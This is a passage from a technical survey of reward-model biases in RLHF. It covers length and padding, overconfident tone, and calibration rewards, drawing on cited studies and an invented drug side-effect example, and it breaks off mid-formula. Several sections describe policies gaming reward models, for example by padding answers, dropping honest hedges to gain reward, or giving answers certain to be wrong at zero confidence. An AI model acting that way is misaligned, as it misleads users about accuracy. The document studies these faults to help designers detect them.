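Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called AdapAlpaca to reduce the influence of length. The ordinary version, AlpacaEval, compares a model's answer to each instruction with a fixed reference answer, and these references average 364 words. AdapAlpaca has five reference answers for each instruction, one written for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words, and compares the model's answer with the reference in the same range.

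Human judges preferred concise answers to the fixed reference 10.8% of the time, and to a reference in the same length range 29.6% of the time. For detailed answers, the rate fell from 61.6% with the fixed reference to 56.0% with the length-matched one. GPT-4's preference rates on AdapAlpaca were within about one percentage point of the human ones.

Hu and colleagues also criticize the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often an answer would win if both answers had the same length. The concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, while human judges gave them 10.8%. But the human figure includes the effect of length, which the adjustment is designed to remove. The human figure from AdapAlpaca, 29.6%, is a fairer comparison and much closer to 35.2%.

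Comparing answers of similar length can show whether a model has improved in other ways. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training lengthened its answers from 184 to 267 words on average. Its win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval, and most of that improvement (7.0 points) remained on AdapAlpaca, which uses reference answers of similar length.

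AdapAlpaca matches lengths only roughly, so it would treat A, B and C as equally long because all three have under 200 words. With exact matching, a reward model that scored answers only by word count would give B and C the same score. A tester would learn from this that the model ignores completeness, but would have to compare A with B to learn that it also rewards padding.

### Training on pairs that separate content from length

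Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train reward models on both kinds of comparison. They use a language model to edit existing answers. Some edits change the length but keep the content, for example by adding or removing filler. Others make the content worse at roughly the same length, for example by removing details. The first kind resembles going from A to B, and the second resembles going from C to B.

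Kim and colleagues first used the edits to look for length bias. They chose pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and scored each pair with a reference reward model. They then adjusted the length of one answer to match the other while trying to preserve its content. If the reward model reversed its ranking in more than half of these comparisons, they classified the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. The rate could be quite different for ordinary pairs, in which the preferred answer isn't always longer.

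A reversal is good evidence of length bias if the longer answer contained padding. If the longer answer had no padding, the edit may have removed something useful. For example, if C were cut to 54 words, a reward model could reasonably score A higher for its fuller explanations. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the content was unchanged, but it accepted more than 99% of these edits. Either the edits were very good or the classifier missed some lost content.

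The training labels have a similar weakness. When a ranking reversed, Kim and colleagues trained the new reward model to reproduce the reversed ranking, assuming that any preference between answers of equal length reflects their content. The labels therefore depend on the reference reward model, which they had just found to be biased. If that model scored the shortened C below A, the new model would be trained to give a higher score to the answer that mentions fewer side effects.

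In an extended version of the paper (2025), they state the aim as two conditions on the reward $R$, where $C$ now stands for an answer's content:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial L} \approx 0 \qquad \text{while} \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial C} \neq 0$$

Under the first condition, changing an answer's length without changing its content should barely affect the reward. If the answer is already at its minimum length, a tester can check this only by adding words.

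Training on the edited pairs reduced the reward model's preference for long answers. Kim and colleagues tested the model on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model scored the shorter answer higher in 24.9% of these pairs, and the retrained model did so in 49.3%, a large change but still no better than chance. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%.

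The results were better when the reward models were used to train policies. The policy trained on the new reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter on average than those of the policy trained on the original. Its win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 32.6%, up from 28.5%, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, up from 19.0%.

A reward model that always scored the shorter answer higher would be 100% accurate on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Testers therefore also need pairs in which the longer answer is better.

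### Correct answers that lose because they are long

Fein and colleagues tested this with grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared a wrong solution (184 words on average) with a concise correct solution (171 words on average). They then had a language model lengthen the correct solution, to an average of 477 words, and compared the longer version with the same wrong solution. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model preferred the correct solution.

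| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they had similar lengths. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct solution was longer, so it would appear more accurate on a benchmark where correct answers tend to be long. The other four models became less accurate when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this curation can create a bias against long answers.

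The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation, more detailed steps and additional context, so the verbose solutions weren't pure padding. Some pupils would find such a solution more useful and others would find it tedious. But it is hard to defend a reward model that prefers a wrong solution because it is shorter. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a fault even if the two correct solutions aren't equally good. The main uncertainty is whether the longer solutions contained new mistakes, since the prompt only told the rewriter to keep the final answer.

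Fein and colleagues also require a reward model to be equally accurate with the concise and verbose solutions. This stricter standard is harder to justify. Designers who prefer concise mathematics might accept a small penalty for length, and therefore a small drop in accuracy on close cases, but probably not AllenAI-Llama-8B's drop of 25 percentage points.

The same four newer models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks. The correlations between length and reward ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. A designer who looked only at these figures might add a length penalty, which would make the problem in mathematics worse.

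### Overcorrection

*Overcorrection* means removing so much of a reward model's sensitivity to a feature that the model becomes worse at recognizing quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes two causes. One is that the correction is too strong, and weakening it solves the problem. The other is that the correction removes part of the feature that carries information about quality, and changing the correction's strength usually doesn't help.

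The drug answers illustrate the first cause. Suppose the designers subtract a fixed penalty for every word.

| Penalty per word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1/120 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1/60 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1/45 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

A penalty of 1/120 removes the reward for padding and leaves C ahead. A and C tie at 1/60, and any larger penalty makes best-of-n selection choose A, so the patient learns about three side effects instead of five.

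Designers can also estimate the correction from data. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the bias from the average reward of similar answers and subtracts it. When this method was applied to length, 33 reward models improved by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench.

A correction of this kind can remove the reward for completeness when most long answers are complete. Suppose a tester subtracts from each answer's reward the average for answers of exactly the same length, and there are nine copies of C for every copy of B. The average reward for a 90-word answer is then 1.57, so C's corrected score is 0.03. A is the only 54-word answer, so its corrected score is zero, and C's lead over A falls from 0.6 to 0.03. If every 90-word answer were a copy of C, that lead would disappear.

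A low correlation between reward and length across prompts can hide a length bias among answers to the same prompt. When *Reward Bias Substitution* applied the correction of Huang and colleagues to five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models then tended to give longer answers lower rewards. The bias within a prompt matters more in practice because best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt.

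### Prompts that call for longer answers

A single correction for all prompts is likely to be too strong for some and too weak for others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to "explain to me like I'm five", where they expect users to want detail, with a question about what makes garlic taste spicy, where a direct answer is enough. They propose a reward model that adjusts the weight it gives to length:

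$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x)\,\ell(x, y)$$

The quality score $q$ is trained to be uncorrelated with length, the length score $\ell$ is trained to follow it, and the weight $w$ depends only on the prompt.

The table compares this method with two described earlier: balancing the training data by length, and giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. It shows how often each reward model disagreed with human raters.

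| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where the shorter answer won | Pairs where the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.8% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 40.9% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Separate outputs | 42.1% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive weight | 36.8% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two uniform corrections reduced errors only when raters preferred the shorter answer. The model with the adaptive weight made slightly fewer errors overall than the standard model.

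These figures don't show that the adaptive model learned which prompts deserve longer answers. Bu and colleagues call the last two columns length-neutral and length-sensitive, but they sorted pairs by which answer won. The question about garlic would count as length-sensitive if a rater happened to choose the longer answer. Better evidence comes from their test on online forums about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Across these forums, the adaptive model's reliance on length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than did that of the model with separate outputs. The test doesn't show whether the raters were responding to useful detail or to padding.

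The method also has trouble distinguishing useful words from padding. If the prompt asks about side effects and $w$ is large, B and C receive about the same length bonus, to the extent that $\ell$ follows the word count. The quality score must then separate them, but training discourages this score from rewarding completeness when complete answers are usually longer.

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the standard model. The policy trained with the adaptive weight won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. The policy trained with balanced data won 25% and lost 45%, and its answers were less than half as long as the standard policy's. Balancing the data seems to have overcorrected for length, although GPT-4o's judgments may have been biased towards longer answers.

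The adaptive method worked less well when Zheng and colleagues, who developed a competing method, applied it to reward models that score steps in mathematical solutions. With solutions from three language models, it selected correct ones less often on average than the unmodified reward model did, and the solutions it selected were longer.

### Choosing a length test for the prompt

For the question about side effects, designers can combine two requirements:

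$$r(C) > r(A) \ge r(B)$$

The first requirement detects overcorrection, because C names two more real side effects and has no padding. The second detects a reward for padding. An invariance test would require A and B to score equally, but this requirement also allows A to score higher, since the designers may prefer concise answers. The invented reward model meets the first requirement but fails the second. A model that meets both will also score C above B, so the designers don't need a separate test comparing answers of equal length.

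Testers should pad an answer by adding words that clearly contribute nothing, such as a repeated sentence, instead of asking a language model for a more verbose answer. They should also start from several answers with different amounts of padding, because one repeated sentence might not affect a reward model's score, while a long introduction might raise it.

Other prompts need different tests:

| Prompt | Suitable test |
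|---|---|
| A fact or command with an agreed shortest answer | Words beyond the minimum never raise the reward |
| A mathematics problem | Every correct solution outscores every wrong one, whether each is concise or verbose |
| A request for detail or a full list | More relevant content raises the reward and padding does not |
| A request with a word limit | An answer within the limit outscores one with the same content that exceeds it |

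The mathematics test needs to pair concise and verbose correct solutions with concise and verbose wrong ones, in all four combinations. Fein and colleagues varied only the length of the correct solution and found that some models penalize verbosity. Comparing a concise correct solution with a verbose wrong one would show directly whether DeBERTa's preference for long solutions leads it to score wrong solutions above correct ones.

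Ordinary preference data can supplement these tests if designers report errors separately for pairs where raters preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A large difference suggests a problem with length, but equal error rates aren't necessarily the right target, because the longer answer may be better more often for some kinds of prompts than for others.

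## Confident tone and correctness

Length and completeness are hard to separate because every side effect takes some words to explain. Nothing similar ties tone to correctness. Suppose a drug causes dizziness but not hair loss. A writer can easily produce all four combinations:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "It causes dizziness" | "I think it causes dizziness" |
| Wrong | "It causes hair loss" | "I think it causes hair loss" |

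Language models also produce all four combinations of confidence and correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with a key detail removed. Their figures imply that about 50% of the attempted answers were right and unhedged, 33% wrong and unhedged, 11% wrong and hedged, and 6% right and hedged. A tester would therefore have plenty of examples for comparing confident and hedged answers at the same level of correctness.

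Changing the tone changes the claim, as with the earlier sentences about dizziness. If a drug doesn't cause hair loss, "it causes hair loss" is false, but "it may cause hair loss" can still be a fair summary of the evidence, for instance if two patients lost hair during a trial and nobody knows why.

Because confidence usually helps a right answer and harms a wrong one, averaging a reward model's sensitivity to confidence over both can be misleading. If half of the answers are right, a model that adds 0.3 to confident right answers and subtracts 0.3 from confident wrong ones has an average sensitivity of zero, the same as a model whose scores don't depend on tone. Testers therefore need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

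### Tone as style, as a claim and as evidence

Tone is sometimes only a matter of style. "Side effects include dizziness" sounds more authoritative than "one thing you get with this drug is dizziness", but both state the same fact with the same certainty, so an ordinary invariance test works in such cases.

Tone can also express how certain a speaker is. A doctor who says "I'm fairly sure it's the tablets" tells the patient there is some doubt, while "it's the tablets" doesn't, so designers shouldn't require the two sentences to earn the same reward.

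A judge who can't check an answer can use its tone as evidence of whether it is right. For example, a patient who can't look up the answer may reasonably trust a doctor who answers at once over one who hesitates, because doctors who know the answer tend to hesitate less. The patient cares about correctness and uses tone to estimate it.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives some evidence that people use hedges in this way. Correct answers received an average correctness rating of 59.3 out of 100 when they were hedged, compared with 81.9 when they were not. The study found no statistically significant differences between the two conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

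### When every answer sounds confident

Suppose 80% of a policy's confident answers are right, compared with 50% of its hedged ones. A judge who can't check the answers has to choose between one confident answer and one hedged answer. If the two are right or wrong independently, only the confident one is right in 40% of pairs (0.8 × 0.5), and only the hedged one in 10% (0.2 × 0.5). When exactly one answer is right, a judge who chooses the confident one will therefore be correct four times out of five.

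A reward model can learn the same preference for confident answers from raters who make no mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist uses the leaflet to label the pairs in which exactly one answer is right, and the reward model can't distinguish real side effects from false ones. The confident answer wins 80% of these comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these results best when confident answers score $\ln 4$ (about 1.39) higher.

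If developers then train the policy against this reward model, the policy can gain reward by dropping its hedges. This adds 1.39 to the reward for the half of the answers that were hedged, without making any more accurate. Every answer is now confident, so tone no longer helps the judge. 65% of the answers are right, so a reader who still expects confident answers to be right 80% of the time will overestimate their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

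Readers also lose a way of finding mistakes. Before training, 35 of every 100 answers were wrong, 10 of them confident and 25 hedged. A reader with time to check 50 answers could check the hedged ones and find 25 of the 35 mistakes. After training, the reader would find 17 or 18 on average by checking any 50.

A bonus of 1.39 for confident tone is therefore reasonable for ranking a fixed set of answers from the original policy, but it is a poor target for training because a policy can change its tone without becoming more accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that penalizing length during training had the side effect of making a policy more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

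In the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, tone was a weak clue to correctness. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the models hedged so rarely that 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half.

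The models also hedged little when a question lacked a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the chief Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail in about a third of these cases and answered the rest. Their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The study didn't compare the models with their earlier versions, so it can't show whether training on preferences weakened the link between tone and accuracy.

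### Ranking four kinds of answer

Fein and colleagues replace the invariance test with an order test that covers both tone and correctness. Let $C$ be a correct answer stated directly and $I$ an incorrect one, and let $+U$ mark an added expression of uncertainty. If a reward model is capable of the task, they require

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

They tested this on four sets of questions, using the "I'm not entirely sure" hedge described earlier. The table shows how often each reward model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer stated directly, for grade-school mathematics and for PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. The last column shows the average drop, across all four sets, in how often the model picked the correct answer over a direct wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

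| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored higher: mathematics | Hedged wrong answer scored higher: PlausibleQA | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 31.2% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 6.0% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 23.9% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 62.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 8.3% | 27.1 |

All five reward models generally preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one, except AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. In mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Few designers would choose a wrong answer to avoid a needless hedge, though they may disagree about how much such a hedge matters.

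The condition that the reward model is capable of the task matters. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its score depends only on tone. Then $r(C) = r(I)$ and $r(C+U) = r(I+U)$, and the required order holds only if all four scores are equal. The order test therefore becomes an invariance test for tone. This reward model would fail it if trained on the pharmacist's accurate labels, because they would give it a bonus of 1.39 for confidence.

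Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether each reward model had ranked the answers correctly when none were hedged. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one for 98.8% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 87.2% of those it had ranked incorrectly. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured directness mostly on questions it had ranked correctly, which is closer to what designers would want.

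The wording of the uncertainty matters too. Another test added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to correct answers and measured how strongly the highest-reward label correlated with whether the reward model had recognized the answer as correct. The correlation was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35, although that model had almost always penalized the hedge when it was a full sentence. It was close to zero for DeBERTa. A tester who tried only one way of expressing doubt could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a model.

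### Confidence scores added to the same answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, earlier ran a similar experiment with numbers. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). They tested the reward model ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model whose probabilities can serve as rewards.

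Both models usually gave an answer a higher reward with a high confidence score than with a low one, whether the answer was chosen or rejected. They ranked many more pairs incorrectly when the chosen answer had the low score and the rejected answer had the high one.

Adding a confidence score leaves the original answer's wording unchanged, but the edit isn't fully isolating because the score is a claim about the answer. A good reward model might well respond to that claim. High scores also raised the reward for rejected answers, which is evidence of a fault because most of those answers presumably deserved low scores.

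Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why policies become overconfident. On a set of common-sense questions, two language models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly scores near the top of the scale afterwards.

To correct this, they gave the reward model further training with two requirements. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, as before:

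$$r(y_w, \text{high}) > r(y_w, \text{low}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(y_l, \text{low}) > r(y_l, \text{high})$$

These match the first and last comparisons in Fein and colleagues' order, but with "chosen" and "rejected" in place of "correct" and "incorrect". A rejected answer could be correct but badly explained, and training would then teach the reward model to score a true claim higher when it is stated with low confidence.

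For a Llama 3 policy answering the common-sense questions directly, the new reward model reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.173 to 0.121. Accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4% to 77.1%. But the policy's stated confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Lower confidence on all its answers could produce this pattern.

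### Lucky guesses and honest hedges

A designer might object to the first step in Fein and colleagues' order. Suppose a policy's evidence gives a 50% chance that a drug causes dizziness, and the drug does cause it. The policy could say "it causes dizziness" or "it may cause dizziness, but I'm not sure". Under this order, the hedged answer never scores higher, even though it describes the evidence accurately and the flat statement exaggerates it.

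One reply is that a reward model receives only the text, so it can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge. Designers can still make guessing unprofitable on average. Let $g$ be the extra reward for stating a right answer confidently instead of hedging it, and let $h$ be the extra reward for hedging a wrong answer instead of stating it confidently. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, confidence earns more on average when

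$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $h = 0.2$, a confident tone raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 67% likely to be right. With $g = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, it raises the expected reward for any claim that is more than 25% likely to be right, so the policy would gain by confidently stating some claims that are probably false. Both pairs satisfy the required order, so an order test can't show whether a reward model encourages honest hedging, which depends on the sizes of the differences.

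For most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the problem is worse. If a direct answer gets a higher reward whether it is right or wrong, then $g$ is positive and $h$ is negative. A policy then gets a higher reward for sounding confident than for admitting doubt, whatever the value of $p$.

The objection is stronger for questions without a settled answer. If a patient asks "will this drug make me dizzy?" and one patient in ten gets dizzy, the best answer gives that figure. A flat "no" is worse even if the patient turns out to be fine, because nobody could have known that in advance. For such questions, designers should reject the requirement that $r(C) \ge r(C+U)$.

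The order also leaves out refusals. The honesty rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong, 2 to a hesitant answer that is entirely wrong, and 3 to a refusal ("I don't know"). Fein and colleagues also rank the hesitant wrong answer above the confident one.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

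The Brier score, a rule that forecasters have used since 1950, gives a way to set these differences. Suppose an answer includes a stated confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is $(q-a)^2$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-a)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $q = p$, so the best strategy is to state the true chance. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

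Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with a reward for being right:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The table shows the reward for stating 90% or 50% confidence.

| | 90% confidence | 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.25 |

These rewards follow Fein and colleagues' order, and a lucky guess stated with 90% confidence earns more than an honest 50%. But a policy with an even chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 if it states 90% confidence and 0.25 if it states 50%. Given only these two options, stating 90% gives a higher average reward when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

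The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a policy could avoid any penalty by answering "unknown" and stating a confidence of zero. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*).

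With Damani and colleagues' reward, a policy that states its true chance of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so it earns more as it becomes more accurate. Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes this average to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On such questions, the policy would earn more by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan and colleagues observed this on the hardest questions in a dataset with some source passages removed, where accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness only, 20.3% with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 9.6% with the doubled weight.

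Training can make stated confidence much more useful. Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0%, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so the stated confidence was useless for finding mistakes. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, calibration error was 0.03 and AUROC was 0.69. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.54, so training for correctness alone had removed little information in this case.

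The same reward worked badly in a study of models that search for information before answering. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that it reduced a small model's calibration error from 0.528 to 0.091 but cut its accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. One likely reason is that the expected reward, $p^2$, rises very slowly when $p$, the chance of a right answer, is near zero. Raising $p$ from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 when the reward is for correctness alone. The combined reward still favors accuracy in theory, but it gives a policy that is usually wrong little incentive to improve.

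Xuan and colleagues point out that right and wrong answers both earn zero if their stated confidence is zero. They tried a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy recovered to 45.5%, but calibration error was 0.303, much higher than with the original combination.

Models also tend to state only a few different confidence values. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that right and wrong answers often shared the same stated confidence, even after training with a scoring rule. They instead calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to two reserved symbols, and trained this value directly with a squared error. Among the half of the mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.2% for Damani and colleagues' method. Users would benefit only if developers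 displayed the number or used it to choose the wording of the answer.

### Different certainty for different claims

A single confidence score doesn't suit an answer that makes several claims. Answer C names five side effects, and the evidence might be strong for four and weak for the fifth. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to split a long answer into separate claims and give a confidence level for each. They found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together encouraged the model to give every claim high confidence, so they trained the two in separate stages.

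The calibration stage used pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence scores, and trained the model to prefer the answer whose scores better matched an outside check of the facts. The two answers in a pair therefore need not be equally good, even though their claims are the same.

The training helped the model produce more correct claims, but it didn't consistently make the stated confidence more accurate. On a set of biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% over the full training, but calibration error also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. On FactBench, another set of questions, the AUROC improved from 0.541 to 0.667.

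Designers can test a reward model in a similar way with three versions of answer C: one that states all five side effects confidently, one that hedges all five, and one that hedges only the doubtful side effect. The third should score highest. A model that rewards confidence in general would score the first version highest, and a model that rewards caution in general would score the second highest.

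## Comparing the reward for a feature with the value people give it

An order test specifies which answer should score higher, but not by how much. When no edit can isolate a feature, designers can test the amount by showing human judges the same two answers that the reward model scored. They then require the difference in reward to equal the improvement the judges see, instead of requiring zero sensitivity to the feature.

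This criterion compares marginal sensitivity with the human-attributed gain. Marginal sensitivity is the extra reward for a small increase in a feature of a given answer, and the human-attributed gain is the improvement that judges assign to the same increase. Both depend on the starting answer. For example, listing a fourth side effect probably helps a patient more than listing a fourteenth.

The edit doesn't need to isolate the feature. C has two more side effects than A and is also 36 words longer, but the judges read the extra words too, so their verdict already includes the value they give those words.

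Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the criterion in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They argued that a language model that replaces human raters should favour long answers exactly as much as people do. On a set of human-rated conversations, GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer and often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. A bias measure based on this difference in agreement was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

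Such a gap can arise even if the model favors length no more than people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a model does so equally often but independently. The model then agrees with 60% of the people who chose the longer answer and 40% of those who chose the shorter one. Comparing how often people and the model choose the longer answer is safer.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of twelve language-model judges with those of people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The models chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. A standard of zero sensitivity to length would count all 14.9 points above 50% as error, while the matching criterion counts only the 4.7 points by which the models exceeded people. In judgments of overall quality, this excess was close to zero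 when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

### Putting rewards and judgements on one scale

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference in reward is a prediction about choices, expressed in log-odds. A tester can convert the judges' actual choices to the same units. If a share $p$ of judges prefer the changed answer to the original, the human-attributed gain is

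$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is zero when the judges split evenly, positive when most prefer the changed answer and negative when most prefer the original. The excess reward is the difference in reward minus $g$.

Suppose 45% of judges prefer B to A and 70% prefer C to A. The table compares these invented figures with the rewards from the drug example.

| Answer compared with A | Judges who prefer it | Human-attributed gain | Extra reward | Share the reward predicts | Excess reward |
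|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (padding) | 45% | −0.20 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.50 |
| C (two more effects) | 70% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 65% | −0.25 |

The reward model gives too much reward for padding and too little for completeness. An order test that compares C with A would not detect that completeness is under-rewarded, because C still scores higher than A.

The two faults can combine to make the reward model favor an answer that most judges would not. If padding and side effects each add to the reward at a constant rate, as in the formula from the section on length, an answer that names three side effects and adds 40 words of padding scores 1.33, while a concise answer that names four scores 1.30. If the judges' gains are also constant, about 66% of them would prefer the concise answer.

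Real judges also respond differently to the two comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models on answers padded with filler and on answers cut short. Claude and GPT-4o penalized the filler but still favoured the complete answer over the shortened one. The Gemini and Llama models favoured length in both cases. A single figure for length preference would hide this difference.

A panel of judges may be too small to show whether a mismatch is real. With 100 judges, the 95% interval for the gain from A to C runs from about 0.42 to 1.27, which includes the reward model's 0.60. Ruling out a match would take about 300 judges. The fault with padding is easier to establish because the interval for B runs from −0.59 to 0.19, which excludes the reward of 0.30.

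### Why raw rewards from two models can't be compared

Suppose a second reward model gives B 3 points more than A and C 6 points more. Its reward for padding is ten times as large as the first model's, but it isn't ten times as biased, because it ranks every pair the same way and best-of-n selection would return the same answers.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward does matter, but it matters only relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. As *Reward Bias Substitution* sets out, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

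$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a developer can undo the change with one setting.

A tester can remove the difference in scale by fitting one number $T$ for each reward model. If $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between two responses, the tester chooses the $T$ for which $\sigma(\Delta r/T)$ best predicts human choices on a broad set of ordinary pairs. The tester then compares $\Delta r/T$ with the gain people attribute to the feature. If $T$ is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second, their rewards for padding are both 0.3 after dividing by $T$.

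Ratios can be compared without knowing $T$. Under either model, 36 words of padding receive half as much reward as two side effects. The judges value the padding at −0.20 and the side effects at 0.85, a ratio of about −0.24. No change of scale can make the models' ratio match the judges', because one is positive and the other is negative.

The scale of the human figures matters too, because careless judging pulls every gain towards zero. If a fifth of the judges picked at random, the share preferring C would fall from 70% to 66% and the gain from 0.85 to 0.66, which would make a reward of 0.60 look almost right.

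*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) estimates how much each of a set of features changes an answer's chance of winning, separately for people and for each of three language models. The estimates come from more than 27,000 pairs and hold length and the other features constant. A focus on concrete structures and measurable processes, rather than on flexibility and uncertainty, raised the win rate with all three models and lowered it with people. The researchers didn't edit the answers, so a feature may still stand in for something they didn't measure. But the people and the models judged the same pairs, so the difference between them is real even if something unmeasured causes it.

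### Pairs in which one feature makes up for another

Testers can also build pairs of answers that judges find equally good overall, by improving one feature and worsening another until the judges split evenly between the two answers. A reward model that matches the judges gives both answers in such a compensated pair the same score.

Padding can offset the value of naming a side effect in this way. In the example, the judges value two more effects at 0.85, or about 0.42 each, and 36 words of padding at −0.20. If the value per effect and per word is constant, about 76 words of padding cancel the benefit of one more effect. A tester could therefore compare A with a 148-word answer that names four effects in 72 words and adds 76 words of padding. The judges would value the two answers equally, but the reward model would score the padded answer 0.93 higher and predict that 72% of people would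 choose it.

In general, let $V(k, s)$ be the judges' valuation of an answer with $k$ effects and $s$ words of padding, and let $R(k, s)$ be its reward. For small changes $\Delta k$ and $\Delta s$, the judges are indifferent and the reward is unchanged when

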